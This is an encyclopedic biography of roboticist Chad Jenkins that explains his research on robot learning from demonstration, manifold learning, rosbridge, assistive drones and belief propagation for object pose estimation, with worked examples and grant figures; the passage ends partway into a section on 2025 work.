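# Odest Chadwicke "Chad" Jenkins: a career from Georgia Tech and USC to Michigan Robotics

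## Education and doctoral research, to 2004

Odest Chadwicke "Chad" Jenkins (born 1974) is an American computer scientist and roboticist. He is a professor in the Robotics Department at the University of Michigan, where he works on robots that learn tasks by watching people, and on the perception and software those robots use.

Jenkins studied computer science and mathematics at Alma College in Michigan and graduated in April 1996. He then completed a master's degree in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in June 1998 and a doctorate under the roboticist Maja Matarić at the University of Southern California (USC) in December 2003. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Jenkins, 2024) also lists a postdoctoral post in USC's Robotics Research Lab from November 2003 to June 2004, which he left for Brown University.

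### From video games to simulated bodies

Brown University's 2014 news item *Jenkins on ‘Cool Jobs’ at World Science Festival* traces Jenkins's career to an Atari 2600 console he received at age seven. He thought he could improve on the games he played, wrote simple ones on an Apple IIe and a 386 PC, and later went to graduate school to learn computer graphics. The news item wrongly places his doctorate at Georgia Tech.

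At Georgia Tech he worked with Jessica Hodgins, whose research spanned graphics and robotics. Animators traditionally draw or pose a figure frame by frame. In physics-based animation, the programmer gives the figure a body with masses and joints and writes a controller that sets the force at each joint. The computer then calculates the movement from the laws of mechanics. The controller has to keep the figure from falling over, and someone building a walking robot faces much the same problem, with motors in place of simulated forces. Jenkins told Brown University that this was how he started in robotics. He had found that he liked inventing technology more than making games.

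His master's project under Hodgins was *A Parameterization for Simulating Dynamic Human Basketball Shooting*. A parameterization describes a family of movements with a few adjustable numbers, so changing one number produces a different shot without requiring a new controller. In his doctoral work, he continued to look for short descriptions of large amounts of movement.

### Teaching humanoids by example

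Jenkins entered USC in 1998 on a predoctoral fellowship. He and Matarić settled on learning from demonstration, which means teaching a robot a task by showing it examples instead of programming it. In USC Viterbi's *Who Trains the Robots?*, Matarić recalls that the field was very new at the time. One established way to demonstrate a movement, such as a tennis stroke, was to push the robot's arm through it by hand. Jenkins wanted the robot to learn from the movement of a human body.

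The attraction was greatest for humanoid robots, because programming them by hand was laborious. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and the programmer has to specify what each one does at every moment, allowing for the fact that moving the shoulder also moves the elbow, wrist and fingers. Even when the robot reaches its goal, its movement may look stiff. In *A Gestural Language For A Humanoid Robot*, a master's thesis on the MIT robot Cog, Edsinger (2001) calls the tempo and grace of human movement very difficult to obtain. Programmers also couldn't count on reusing their work, since code for one humanoid often failed on another whose body differed only slightly.

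Many researchers responded with motion primitives, reusable units of movement, such as a reach or a punch, from which a robot can build longer movements. Neuroscience lent the idea some support. Certain nerve cells in monkeys and humans, called mirror neurons, appear to link the sight of an action such as grasping to the brain structures that carry it out. A robot might likewise use the same primitive to perform a movement and to recognise it in somebody else.

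A designer can choose the primitives, but then the robot has only the movements the designer thought of, divided up as the designer saw fit. Jenkins's dissertation, *Data-driven Derivation of Skills for Autonomous Humanoid Agents*, proposed extracting primitives from motion capture, which records a person's movement as a series of body positions or joint angles, usually with cameras that follow markers on the body. Jenkins also worked on easier ways to collect such data. In 2003 he published a method with C.-W. Chu and Matarić that needed no markers, and in 2004 he worked with N. Miller, M. Kallmann and Matarić on using motion sensors to let a person steer a humanoid without cables.

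Jenkins and Matarić set out the approach in *Performance-derived Behavior Vocabularies*, an article in the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics* of June 2004. The approach starts with a long, continuous recording of joint angles. A program cuts the recording into segments, for instance where a limb finishes one swing and begins another. Each segment becomes a single but unwieldy item of data, since forty joint angles over a hundred frames would make 4,000 numbers.

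Dimension reduction then replaces those thousands of numbers with a few coordinates, which place each segment on a map. On a useful map, two reaches lie close together even if one goes to a high shelf and the other to a low one. A clustering program groups neighbouring segments, and each group becomes a primitive. Interpolation between the examples allows a primitive made from reaches to a few heights to produce reaches to the heights in between. A further round of reduction and grouping finds primitives that regularly follow one another, such as an arm going out and coming back, and joins them into longer behaviours.

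The finished primitive predicts the next posture from the current one. To generate movement, a controller takes the predicted posture as its target, moves there and repeats the process. To recognise movement, a program compares every primitive's prediction with what an observed person does and picks the closest match.

The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to list the primitives in advance. However, the vocabulary includes only movements the performer made, and cutting or mapping the motion badly produces bad primitives. Jenkins and Matarić also used these primitives to control simulated humanoids, which avoids many of the problems that arise with a real robot. Matarić counts the dissertation among the early seminal ones in the field, though she was its adviser.

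### Spatio-temporal Isomap

Every step after the first cut depends on the map, and the standard methods of making one worked poorly for movement. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions along which the data vary most. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points so that the distances between them on the map match the distances in the original data as closely as possible. Isomap, introduced in 2000, applies MDS to distances measured along the data. Two points on neighbouring turns of a coiled spring are close through the air but far apart along the wire, and Isomap uses the distance along the wire. A curved, low-dimensional shape like this inside a space of many dimensions is called a manifold.

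All three methods treat the data as a heap of independent samples and ignore their order in time. With movement this causes two kinds of error. Postures that look alike but belong to different movements land in the same place, and postures that look different but belong to the same stage of the same movement land far apart. Jenkins and Matarić, in *A Spatio-temporal Extension to Isomap Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, presented a remedy at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2004. The method, ST-Isomap for short, comes in one version for continuous recordings and another for recordings already cut into segments. For continuous recordings it has five steps:

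1. Compute the distance D(i, j) between each data point i and the points j in its neighbourhood. This gives a graph in which only neighbours have a direct link. A data point can be a short window of consecutive frames, so that it carries some information about direction and speed.
2. Find the "common temporal neighbours" of each point, which are its best matches at other times. Only the closest moment within any stretch of time can qualify, and the method keeps the K closest of these. Without this rule a posture's best matches would simply be the frames just before and after it. The next point in the recording, i + 1, qualifies automatically.
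3. Shorten the links between points related in time, according to the formula below.
4. Find the shortest path through the graph between every pair of points, with Dijkstra's algorithm, and take its length as the new distance.
5. Apply MDS to the new distances. It chooses map coordinates that minimise E = ‖G − Y‖, where G is the table of shortest-path distances and Y the table of distances on the map.

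The third step uses two constants, c for common temporal neighbours and a for adjacent points in time. The new length D′(i, j) of a link is:

- D(i, j) / (c × a) if j is a common temporal neighbour of i and also the next point;
- D(i, j) / c if j is a common temporal neighbour only;
- D(i, j) / a if j is the next point only;
- a penalty value in all other cases, normally the old distance D(i, j).

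An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the only measurement is the angle of the elbow, and a person reaches for a cup and later withdraws the arm. The elbow is at 90 degrees halfway through the reach and at 91 halfway through the withdrawal. In a second reach, to a slightly different spot, the halfway angle is 95. Judged only by the halfway posture, the first reach is more like the withdrawal (1 degree apart) than the second reach (5 degrees apart).

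With windows of three frames, the first reach is 70, 90, 110, the second is 75, 95, 115, and the withdrawal is 111, 91, 71. The straight-line distance between the two reaches is √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7. Between the first reach and the withdrawal it is √(41² + 1² + 39²), or about 56.6. The second reach is therefore the common temporal neighbour of the first, and with c = 10 their distance falls to 0.87. The withdrawal matches some other withdrawal, so its distance from the first reach stays at 56.6.

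The fourth step extends these matches to points that have no direct match. Suppose a third reach reads 79, 99, 119. It lies 15.6 from the first reach but only 6.9 from the second, so it becomes the second reach's best match, and that link is shortened to 0.69. The path from the first reach to the third through the second is then 0.87 + 0.69 = 1.56, a tenth of the direct distance. All three reaches land at nearly the same spot on the map, although the method never matched the first with the third. Wrong matches spread in the same way, so a single false link can place two unrelated movements close together.

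Jenkins and Matarić tried ST-Isomap on recordings of human movement and on data from a remotely operated humanoid robot. *Manipulation Manifolds*, a 2006 paper by Jenkins, Bodenheimer and Peters, describes a simpler test in which a person repeatedly traced two crescents with mouse clicks and each method mapped the resulting trail. PCA only rotated and stretched the picture. Isomap pushed the crescents apart and lost the order of the clicks. MDS on short time windows turned each trip round a crescent into a separate loop, while ST-Isomap laid the repeated trips on top of one another and gave a more compact result.

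### The Robonaut tests

The humanoid in this work was Robonaut, which NASA's Johnson Space Center developed for use in space. Jenkins and Matarić were part of a team that used it as a testbed under DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Building an autonomous humanoid tool user* (Bluethmann, Ambrose and colleagues, 2004) describes the team's aim as humanoids that work effectively with people and handle tools on their own. Each of Robonaut's two arms has seven joints, and each of its two hands has twelve. An operator usually controls it remotely, seeing through its cameras in a head-mounted display and moving its fingers with sensor gloves, but cannot feel what it touches. The robot outputs 110 numbers about fifty times a second, covering forces, touch, posture and vision.

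Richard Alan Peters of Vanderbilt University and Jenkins asked whether the stream of sensory data from Robonaut contains a simple hidden shape. If each repetition of a task traces roughly the same curve, a robot could use the curve to identify which stage of the task it has reached or to detect that something has gone wrong. Their first study, *Uncovering Manifold Structures in Robonaut's Sensory-data State Space*, appeared in December 2005. *Manipulation Manifolds* followed, with Bobby Bodenheimer as a third author.

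The clearest result came from an experiment in which operators made Robonaut reach for a wrench and grasp it five times at each of nine places. Jenkins and colleagues analysed five of the 45 grasps. PCA showed two clusters with five crossings between them, which revealed little about the order of events. ST-Isomap produced five roughly parallel curves in the shape of a bow tie. These had separate stretches for the reach, the closing of the hand, the hold and the release, but the withdrawal of the arm overlapped with the reach. The researchers could also place a new grasp on this map by interpolation. Five grasps are a small sample, however, and all came from the same simple task.

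The other sensory tests went less well, and Jenkins and colleagues counted one excellent result in the three sensory cases. In one test, the operator fitted a power drill, rigged as a socket driver, onto the four nuts of a wheel, with twenty successful trials and four deliberate failures. ST-Isomap recovered the loop of the repeated action only after much parameter tuning. The simpler windowed MDS did better and even separated different pressures on the nut. In the next test, Robonaut drew the drill from a holster four times, and no method found a meaningful structure. Jenkins and colleagues attributed the holster result to too little data for so much variation. They attributed the trouble with the wheel nuts to ST-Isomap itself, which classifies points as either matching or not within a neighbourhood of fixed size. They thought the right size was difficult or even impossible to choose.

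The data for a fourth task also included the commands sent to the motors. Robonaut had to pick up a chisel and drop it elsewhere, and it succeeded five times and failed eight times. The maps showed clusters, but the motor signals obscured much of the sensory information, so the researchers concluded that they needed a better way to put the two on a common scale. In *Sensory-Motor Manifold Structure Induced by Task Outcome*, Peters, Bodenheimer and Jenkins (2006) examined whether the shape of the data from a pick-and-place task reveals the outcome. An operator guided Robonaut through five successful trials and eight deliberate failures, the same split as before, while the researchers recorded its sensory and motor state eight times a second. With only thirteen trials, one or two unusual attempts could change the result.

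## Brown University and wider access to robots, 2004–2015

Jenkins became an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University in July 2004 and an associate professor in July 2010. From July 2012 to January 2013 he was also a visiting research scientist at Willow Garage, a robotics company in Menlo Park, California. He stayed on the Brown faculty until August 2015.

Jenkins kept working on learning from demonstration, but people now did much of the teaching by remote control. A person drove the robot through a task while a program recorded the sensor readings and the person's commands. This removed the need to match parts of a human body to parts of the robot, but it created a new difficulty because a teacher may respond to the same sensor reading in different ways.

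### Why averaging fails

A control policy is a rule that takes what the robot perceives and returns an action. A robot can learn a policy from examples through regression, which fits a mathematical function to them. Standard regression assumes that each perception has one correct action and treats disagreement among the examples as noise, so it returns roughly their average.

Suppose a robot goalkeeper cannot see the ball, so its teacher sweeps its head from side to side to look for it. In four recorded moments the camera shows an empty field, but the head is turning left at 40 degrees per second in two of them and right at the same speed in the other two. The average command is 0, so a robot that learns the average keeps its head still and never finds the ball.

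Regression gives that answer because it minimises the squared error. A prediction of 0 is wrong by 40 in every case, for an average squared error of 1,600, while a prediction of +40 is right twice and wrong by 80 twice, for an average of 3,200. More examples do not help if they are split the same way.

Roboticists call it perceptual aliasing when situations that need different actions look the same to the robot. The missing information, such as which way the head was already turning, is often in the teacher's memory.

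### Dogged learning

Daniel Grollman, a doctoral student of Jenkins from 2004, worked on this problem with him for several years. Their 2007 paper *Dogged Learning for Robots* came first. Grollman (2010), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, his dissertation, sets out the procedure in full. Teaching and practice alternate freely, and the robot's software repeats the following loop many times a second:

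1. The robot's perception software produces a description of the scene, which the teacher also sees.
2. The learning program proposes an action and attaches a confidence score to it.
3. The teacher may also give a command. If there is none, the teacher's confidence counts as zero.
4. The software uses the confidence scores to choose between the two. If the score is too low, a default controller takes over, and the robot can ask for a demonstration.
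5. If the chosen action differs from the learning program's proposal, the software adds it to the examples and updates the policy.

The teacher can therefore concentrate on the parts the robot gets wrong. Showing the teacher only the robot's view also guards against demonstrations that depend on something the robot cannot detect. However, Grollman knew of no way to stop teachers from using their memory.

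He tested the method on soccer with Sony AIBO robot dogs. The teacher was often a hand-written program, since a person with a remote control gives much noisier examples. A hand-written goalkeeper blocked 69 per cent of 65 shots, and one that learned from it blocked 62 per cent after about two minutes of interactive training. In some failures, the learned goalkeeper's head stopped mid-sweep. Grollman suspected that the program was averaging leftward and rightward movements.

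He compared two strategies for scoring goals. In the simpler one, the robot circles the ball until the goal is behind the ball, then walks up and kicks. The robot can choose every action from the current camera image alone. The hand-written version scored in 46 per cent of 39 attempts and the learned version in 38 per cent.

The better strategy was to walk straight to the ball, trap it under the chin, turn towards the goal and kick. The hand-written version scored 69 per cent of the time, but the version learned by standard regression never scored. The sensor readings are almost identical just before and just after the robot switches from approaching the ball to trapping it, but the command changes from keeping the head down to lifting it. The learned controller mixed the two commands and made trapping movements while the robot was still walking to the ball.

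### Multimap regression

Grollman and Jenkins's answer was to learn several policies at once. Grollman calls a policy with one action per perception a unimap and one with several possible actions a multimap. If K policies overlap, the probability of an action a given a perception s is

P(a | s) = (1/K) × [N(π₁(s), σ²) + … + N(π_K(s), σ²)],

where π₁ to π_K are the separate policies and N(π(s), σ²) is a bell curve centred on a policy's chosen action, with variance σ². In the goalkeeper example K is 2 and the curves are centred on +40 and −40. The robot picks one of them, so the head turns.

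The algorithm also has to find K, since the teacher does not label the stages of the task. Grollman's method, Realtime Overlapping Gaussian Expert Regression (ROGER), assigns each example to an existing "expert", which is a small policy, or to a new one. Experts with more examples are more likely to receive the next. If expert A has seven examples and expert B has three, the starting odds for the next example under Grollman's soccer-test setting are 7 to 3 to 0.5 for A, B and a new expert, or roughly 67, 29 and 5 per cent. ROGER then adjusts these odds according to how well the example matches each expert's perceptions and actions.

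With ROGER the robot scored in 31 per cent of attempts at the better strategy, compared with none under standard regression. Against the learned goalkeeper, the learned scorer did not manage any shots. The robot also had considerable help from the hand-written program. ROGER found 85 experts where that program had four stages. Some of the extra divisions made sense, such as separate experts for turning left and right towards the goal, but there were too many to use directly. Grollman used the original program's stage labels to merge them into four, and its rules decided when to switch between them. The experiment showed that a robot could learn the parts of a task from mixed examples, but it did not show a robot learning the whole task.

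ROGER also ignored the order of events, a weakness Jenkins had tried to remove from mapping methods in his doctoral work. A robot that makes a new choice at every moment may switch between left and right so quickly that it hardly moves. In 2010 Jesse Butterfield, Sarah Osentoski, Trevor Jay and Jenkins published a multivalued regression method for time-ordered data.

### Tracking people with simulated physics

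Jenkins also wanted robots to perceive people. One early project applied the motion primitives from his dissertation to perception (Tarbox, 2007, *Prof. Chad Jenkins awarded three-year grant from the Office of Naval Research*). Another produced a robot that followed a person and responded to gestures and spoken commands. The graduate student Matthew Loper was lead author of the paper on this robot, and Chris Jones of the robot maker iRobot was among the contributors (Brown University, 2009). Jones, Jenkins and Loper later received a US patent on cooperative behaviour in remote vehicles.

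Marek Vondrak, Leonid Sigal and Jenkins worked on recovering a person's movements from ordinary video. A single camera gives little information about depth, so several postures may fit the same image. A common remedy is Bayesian filtering, in which a program keeps many guesses about the posture, predicts how each will change by the next frame, and gives more weight to the predictions that match the new image. If the predictions ignore physics, the reconstructed person's feet can slide across the floor or sink into it.

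Vondrak, Sigal and Jenkins used a physical simulation for the prediction. MERLOT's *Bodies In Motion*, a catalogue entry for their 2009 video, outlines the method. The simulated person has a controller that compares the current posture with the intended one and applies forces to the joints. The simulator then calculates the movement, including the push of the ground against the feet. Tarbox (2008), in *Chad Jenkins Awarded $1 Million from the Office of Naval Research*, also lists handling collisions between people and the weight of a carried briefcase among the project's goals. A physical model needs values the camera does not show, such as body mass and friction, and errors in these can spoil the estimate.

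The method reverses the physics-based animation Jenkins had studied at Georgia Tech. In a 2012 paper, Jenkins and colleagues including Hodgins, his former adviser there, started from video and worked back to a controller that could reproduce the movement in simulation.

### The presidential award and research funding

Jenkins received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honour for those starting independent careers in these fields, at the White House on 1 November 2007. Brown University's *Two Brown Scientists Receive Top White House Awards* (2007) reports that the Department of Defense nominated him, and describes his work on the building blocks of human motion. Brown CS's *White House Honors Chad Jenkins* (2007) similarly cites the idea that robots learn control and perception better from demonstration than from explicit programming.

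The physics-based tracking project came after the award, which made Jenkins eligible to apply for the Navy grant of about $1 million that funded it. Some sources date the award to 2006. Brown's announcement gives only the date of the ceremony, which does not resolve the difference.

His main grants of the period, with the totals that Jenkins gives in his CV, were:

| Funder | Subject | Project total | Dates |
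|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research | Motion primitives for tracking people and recognising their actions | $380,000 | 2007–2010 |
| Office of Naval Research | Tracking people with simulated physics | $1,008,000 | 2008–2013 |
| Office of Naval Research | Natural interaction between people and robots (led by Jones) | $850,000 | 2007–2010 |
| DARPA | Teams of people and robots for tactical manoeuvres (led by Jones) | $850,000 | 2006–2010 |
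| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Coordinating groups of robots | $300,000 | 2009–2012 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Learning from multivalued demonstrations | $558,000 | 2009–2014 |
| NASA | Assisted remote control of robots over the web | $750,000 | 2013–2016 |

Military agencies supplied about $3.4 million of the $4.7 million in the table, which includes two projects that Jenkins shared with Jones, who led them. The Air Force project used belief propagation, a method that refines estimates of linked uncertain quantities by passing messages between them. Jenkins later applied the same method to robot perception at Michigan.

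The NSF grant also paid for teaching. Brown CS News' *Chad Jenkins Awarded NSF CAREER Grant* (2009) lists plans for undergraduate courses that other colleges could adopt and for standard, affordable robots such as the $700 Brown SmURV. A smaller NSF grant supported his part in ARTSI, an alliance that used robotics to bring underrepresented groups into computing.

### From crowdsourcing to rosbridge

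Learning from demonstration requires many demonstrations, but few people have a robot at home, so Jenkins's group looked for ways to collect examples from volunteers over the internet. *RGame* (Lapping-Carr, 2009), an undergraduate thesis that Jenkins advised, presents a controller based on the Nintendo Wii remote and a networked game in which players help train robots. In the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University (*Dr. Chad Jenkins*, 2014), Jenkins traces rosbridge to this attempt at crowdsourcing.

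The group's robots ran ROS, the Robot Operating System, whose early development centred on Willow Garage. Despite its name, ROS is open-source software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. It divides a robot's software into separate programs called nodes. One node might read the camera, another plan a route and a third drive the wheels. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node subscribed to that topic receives it. A node can also offer a service, which answers requests.

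This worked well among ROS programs but shut out most others. A developer normally had to install ROS, usually on Linux, and build programs with its libraries and message definitions. Web pages could not connect at all, because browsers do not let pages open the direct network connections that ROS nodes use.

In August 2010 the Brown group released a test version of rosjs, a server and a JavaScript library for using ROS from a standard browser. Jay (2010) notes in *Light-weight Javascript Binding for ROS* that users needed no browser plug-ins and developers did not have to recompile their ROS nodes. The approach grew into rosbridge, a protocol for any program that can open a network connection and write JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. In *Rosbridge*, first presented in 2011, Crick, Jay and colleagues (2017) aimed the protocol at "non-ROS users".

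A web page with a steering button might send this message in version 2 of the protocol:

```
{"op": "publish",
 "topic": "/cmd_vel",
 "msg": {"linear":  {"x": 0.2, "y": 0, "z": 0},
         "angular": {"x": 0, "y": 0, "z": 0.5}}}
```

The browser sends the text through a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. The rosbridge server, which runs alongside ROS, reads "publish" as the operation and "/cmd_vel" as the topic, a common name for velocity commands. It turns the text into an ordinary ROS message and publishes it. The node that drives the wheels subscribes to that topic, so it moves the robot forward at 0.2 metres per second while turning it left at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. To receive camera images or sensor readings, the page sends a similar message with "subscribe" as the operation.

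The page's developer needs to know the topic and the message format, but does not need a copy of ROS. However, anyone who can reach an unprotected server can also send commands to the robot.

In a 2011 crowdsourcing study, Christopher Crick, Osentoski, Jay and Jenkins returned to the question of what a teacher should see. People used a web page to guide a robot through a maze. Robots learned more accurately from people who saw only the information available to the robot than from people with a normal video feed, even though those with video drove better. A teacher with video can react to details that are missing from the robot's data, which produces the same kind of conflicting examples that had caused problems for the soccer robots.

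### The remote laboratory and Robot Web Tools

The group also used web access to share expensive robots. The PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms made by Willow Garage, cost about $400,000. *PR2 Remote Lab*, a 2012 paper by Benjamin Pitzer, Osentoski, Jay, Crick and Jenkins, describes a system that let researchers elsewhere develop software for a shared PR2 and run experiments on it. Sharing a robot saves money and makes results easier to check, because a second team can repeat an experiment on the same machine. People on site still have to maintain the robot and put objects back in place.

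Robot Web Tools, an open-source project built around rosbridge, gave developers ready-made parts for robot web pages, such as 3D displays. As the pages became more elaborate, the volume of data became a problem. A steering command is tiny, but an uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel colour image takes up 921,600 bytes. The usual text encoding adds a third, so thirty images a second come to about 37 megabytes, far too much for most home connections.

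A 2015 paper by Russell Toris, Jenkins and five colleagues, *Robot Web Tools: Efficient Messaging for Cloud Robotics*, dealt with this traffic for three heavy kinds of data: images, point clouds (sets of 3D points from a depth sensor) and the constantly changing positions of a robot's parts. The tools compress images and depth data as video. They send only the positions a page has asked for and leave out changes too small to matter.

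### Henry Evans and robots for disabled people

Jenkins thought the most notable of these web applications were those for physically disabled users. The best-known user was Henry Evans, a former Silicon Valley executive. A stroke in 2002 left him unable to speak and almost entirely paralysed, but he could still move his head and use a computer through a head tracker. Evans worked with engineers from several institutions in the Robots for Humanity project, and had already used a PR2 to shave and scratch an itch.

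Jenkins's team adapted a small camera drone so that Evans could fly it from a web browser. He moved his head to steer, and the drone's video appeared on his screen. He could look around a garden or a university campus without leaving his bed. Standard web technology let Evans use the head tracker he already had, so the team did not have to build him a special control device.

Evans and Jenkins presented the work at TEDxMidAtlantic in Washington on 26 October 2013, in a talk called "Meet the Robots for Humanity". Evans took part from California through a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on wheels. Jenkins's University of Michigan page describes the talk as a spin-off from one he gave at National Geographic earlier that year. The flights showed that one experienced and determined user could control a drone this way, but they did not test how well the system would work for other disabled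 people or how much help they would need to set it up.

### The Humanity-Centered Robotics Initiative and other honours

Jenkins founded Brown's Humanity-Centered Robotics Initiative and was involved with it from 2012 to 2015. The initiative brought together researchers from different fields to work on robots that meet social needs and on the ethical questions those robots raise. In 2014 Brown gave him $80,000 to study telepresence robots in nursing homes.

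His research earned him a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2009 and a place in *Popular Science*'s "Brilliant 10" in 2011. National Geographic named him an Emerging Explorer in 2013. He taught Brown's course on building robots from his first term, and enrollment rose from 21 students that term to 59 in spring 2015. Brown gave him the Karen T. Romer Prize for undergraduate advising and mentoring in 2015.

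## Research and teaching at Michigan since 2015

Jenkins joined the University of Michigan in September 2015 as an associate professor of computer science and engineering, and became a full professor in September 2020. Since July 2022 he has been a professor in the new Robotics Department. The department grew out of the university's Robotics Institute, where he was associate director for undergraduate education.

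Jenkins's research group, the Laboratory for Progress (Perceptive Robotics and Grounded Reasoning Systems), works mainly on mobile manipulation, a robot's ability to move around a space and handle the objects in it. On his University of Michigan page, he describes the goal as making the real world "programmable by regular people". Many of the laboratory's experiments use a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera that records depth and colour.

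Homes are difficult for such robots because they are cluttered and objects hide one another. The visible half of a mug, for example, may be consistent with several positions of the whole mug. Much of the laboratory's work has therefore been on scene estimation, which is working out from sensor data which objects are present and where they are.

### Semantic Robot Programming

At Brown, Jenkins's robots learned a task from a teacher who drove them through it. In Semantic Robot Programming, the user arranges the objects as they should end up, and the robot plans the steps. In *Semantic Robot Programming for Goal-Directed Manipulation in Cluttered Scenes*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot with a description of the goal can start from any arrangement, while one that has learned movements can handle only situations like those in its demonstrations. They presented the work at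 a robotics conference in 2018.

The robot looks at the goal scene once and at the present scene later. It processes both in the same way:

1. An object detector draws boxes on the colour image and attaches a label and a confidence score to each.
2. The software lists the possible combinations of boxes. If there are three objects and four boxes, it has four combinations to test.
3. For each combination, it makes 625 guesses ("particles") about the objects' positions and orientations. It draws the depth image that each guess would produce and compares it with the real one. A guess whose image differs by a total distance d gets the weight e^(−λd), where λ is a constant, so poor matches count for very little.
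4. It draws a new set of guesses, favouring those with high weights, shifts each one slightly and repeats the comparison. After 400 rounds it keeps the best guess from the most likely combination.
5. It turns the positions into a scene graph, a list of statements such as "the can is on the box" or "the top of the can is clear".

A planner then searches for a sequence of pick-and-place actions that makes the goal's statements true. Suppose the user shows a can on top of a box, and the robot later finds the box on top of the can. The robot cannot pick up the can while the box is on it, so the planner has it move the box to the table and then put the can on the box. The objects do not have to return to their exact original positions.

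Zeng and colleagues tested the system by having the robot lay out a tray in five goal arrangements, with two starting arrangements for each. The robot succeeded in all ten runs. On a public set of 22 scenes, their estimation method was nearly twice as accurate as D2P, a leading method of the time, when only estimates with small errors counted as correct, and about equally accurate under looser limits. It took around 30 seconds per scene, compared with the 139.74 seconds that D2P's developers had reported.

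The system still needed a 3D model of every object and the number of objects in the scene, and a person checked the chosen grasps before the robot moved. It also estimated the objects one at a time, so an early mistake could affect later estimates. French, Jenkins and colleagues (2023) later extended Semantic Robot Programming to several demonstrations.

### Belief propagation for jointed objects

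Cabinets and tools add another difficulty because their parts move. Describing the pose of a cabinet with three drawers takes nine numbers: six for its position and orientation and one for how far each drawer is open. Ten possible values for each number would give a billion combinations. A standard particle filter, which estimates all nine numbers at once, can easily settle on a wrong answer.

Belief propagation divides the problem into parts by representing the cabinet's frame and three drawers as four nodes in a graph, linked by the joints. Each node has a set of estimates of its part's position, called its belief. The nodes exchange messages about which positions are compatible with the joints, since a drawer can slide out of the frame but cannot float beside it.

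The message from part t to part s gives a score to each possible position x_s:

m(x_s) = ∫ ψ(x_s, x_t) × φ(x_t) × [messages to t from its other neighbours] dx_t

Here ψ measures how well the two positions fit the joint, and φ measures how well position x_t matches the sensor data. The integral sums the result over all possible positions of t. To form the belief about s, the program multiplies the messages sent to s by how well s matches its sensor data.

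Multiplying the messages takes the most computation. Earlier methods represented each message as a mixture of M bell curves, and the exact product of d such mixtures has M^d curves. When the cabinet's frame sends a message to one drawer, it combines the messages from the other two. If each has 400 curves, their product has 160,000, and the number grows each round. Two methods published in 2003, Nonparametric Belief Propagation and PAMPAS, avoided this growth by approximating the product through repeated random sampling, which was also slow.

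In *Pull Message Passing for Nonparametric Belief Propagation*, Desingh, Opipari and Jenkins (2018) changed the order of steps used in older "push" methods, where the sender first combines everything it has received and then produces guesses for the receiver. Their "pull" method starts with the receiver's existing guesses and scores how well each one agrees with the sender's information. Because it scores only those guesses, it never builds the full product of everything the sender has received.

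A simplified cabinet with two drawers and invented numbers shows the calculation. Positions are in centimetres from a mark on the floor, in the direction the drawers open. Each drawer slides out up to 30 cm, so its front must be 0 to 30 cm beyond the front of the frame. The program's three guesses for the bottom drawer are 20, 40 and 90.

For each guess, the program randomly picks a frame position that the joint allows and checks it against the sensor data. It then checks the guess against the top drawer's message to the frame. That message puts the frame at 15 with weight 0.6, 25 with weight 0.3 and 70 with weight 0.1. A bottom drawer at 40 is possible with the frame at 15 or 25 but not 70, so its agreement score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

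| Guess for the bottom drawer | Frame position picked | Match with sensor data | Agreement with the top drawer's message | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The weights then change according to how well each guess matches the sensor data for the bottom drawer. If a blanket covers the drawer and all three guesses match equally well, the weights don't change. A new set of 100 guesses would have about 81 near 40, 18 near 20 and one near 90. The guess of 20 was partly unlucky, because it would also have fitted a closed drawer with the frame at 20, but the program happened to pick 5. Real runs reduce the effect of bad luck by using hundreds of particles and many rounds.

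Desingh and colleagues estimate that computing a PAMPAS message takes about K × D × N² operations, for K rounds of sampling, D incoming messages and N particles, and that computing one of their own takes about N. The second estimate seems too low, since their algorithm as written compares each of the N guesses with all N particles in every incoming message. The clearer saving comes from removing the K sampling rounds. Their PAMPAS test used 50 rounds.

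They compared the methods on a flat pattern, a circle with four jointed arms, hidden among 12 other circles and 100 rectangles. The pull method was at least as accurate as their own version of PAMPAS, and more particles made it more accurate. It also found the pattern when the circle was missing, though this took 34 rounds instead of 24. Newman reports in *A quicker eye for robotics to help in our cluttered, human environments* that the new method took 10 minutes to do what had previously taken more than an hour and a half. Ten minutes was still far too slow for a robot working in a kitchen.

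In *Factored Pose Estimation of Articulated Objects using Efficient Nonparametric Belief Propagation*, Desingh, Lu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a real cabinet with three drawers. In ten runs on each of two scenes, with 400 particles and 100 rounds, it recovered from wrong starting guesses that trapped a standard particle filter. It also gave plausible positions when a blanket or the robot's arm hid part of the cabinet. In a larger test, it estimated the pose of a Fetch robot, modeled as 12 parts, after 1,000 rounds.

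The spread of the guesses also indicates how reliable the estimate is. In one demonstration, the Fetch had to open the bottom drawer but could not see it directly. The guesses varied by more than the limit of 0.25 cm, so the robot lowered its torso for a better view, made a new estimate and opened the drawer. Desingh and colleagues offered this as an illustration and left thorough tests of the limit for later. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2019 as *Efficient nonparametric belief propagation for pose estimation and manipulation of articulated objects*.

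The cabinet system depended on a 3D model and rules the researchers wrote for judging each guess. *Differentiable Nonparametric Belief Propagation* (2021) introduced a version that can be trained end to end, using errors in the final estimate to adjust the earlier steps. The laboratory also worked on glass and other transparent objects, which depth cameras often miss because light passes through them.

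### Language models and new kinds of 3D model

Two papers from 2025 reduce the need for hand-made object models. *OVAL-Grasp* (Tong, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) addresses where a robot should hold an object for a particular task. To scan the barcode on a can, for example, a robot must not cover the barcode with its gripper. A method that uses only shape cannot find the barcode, because it is flat.

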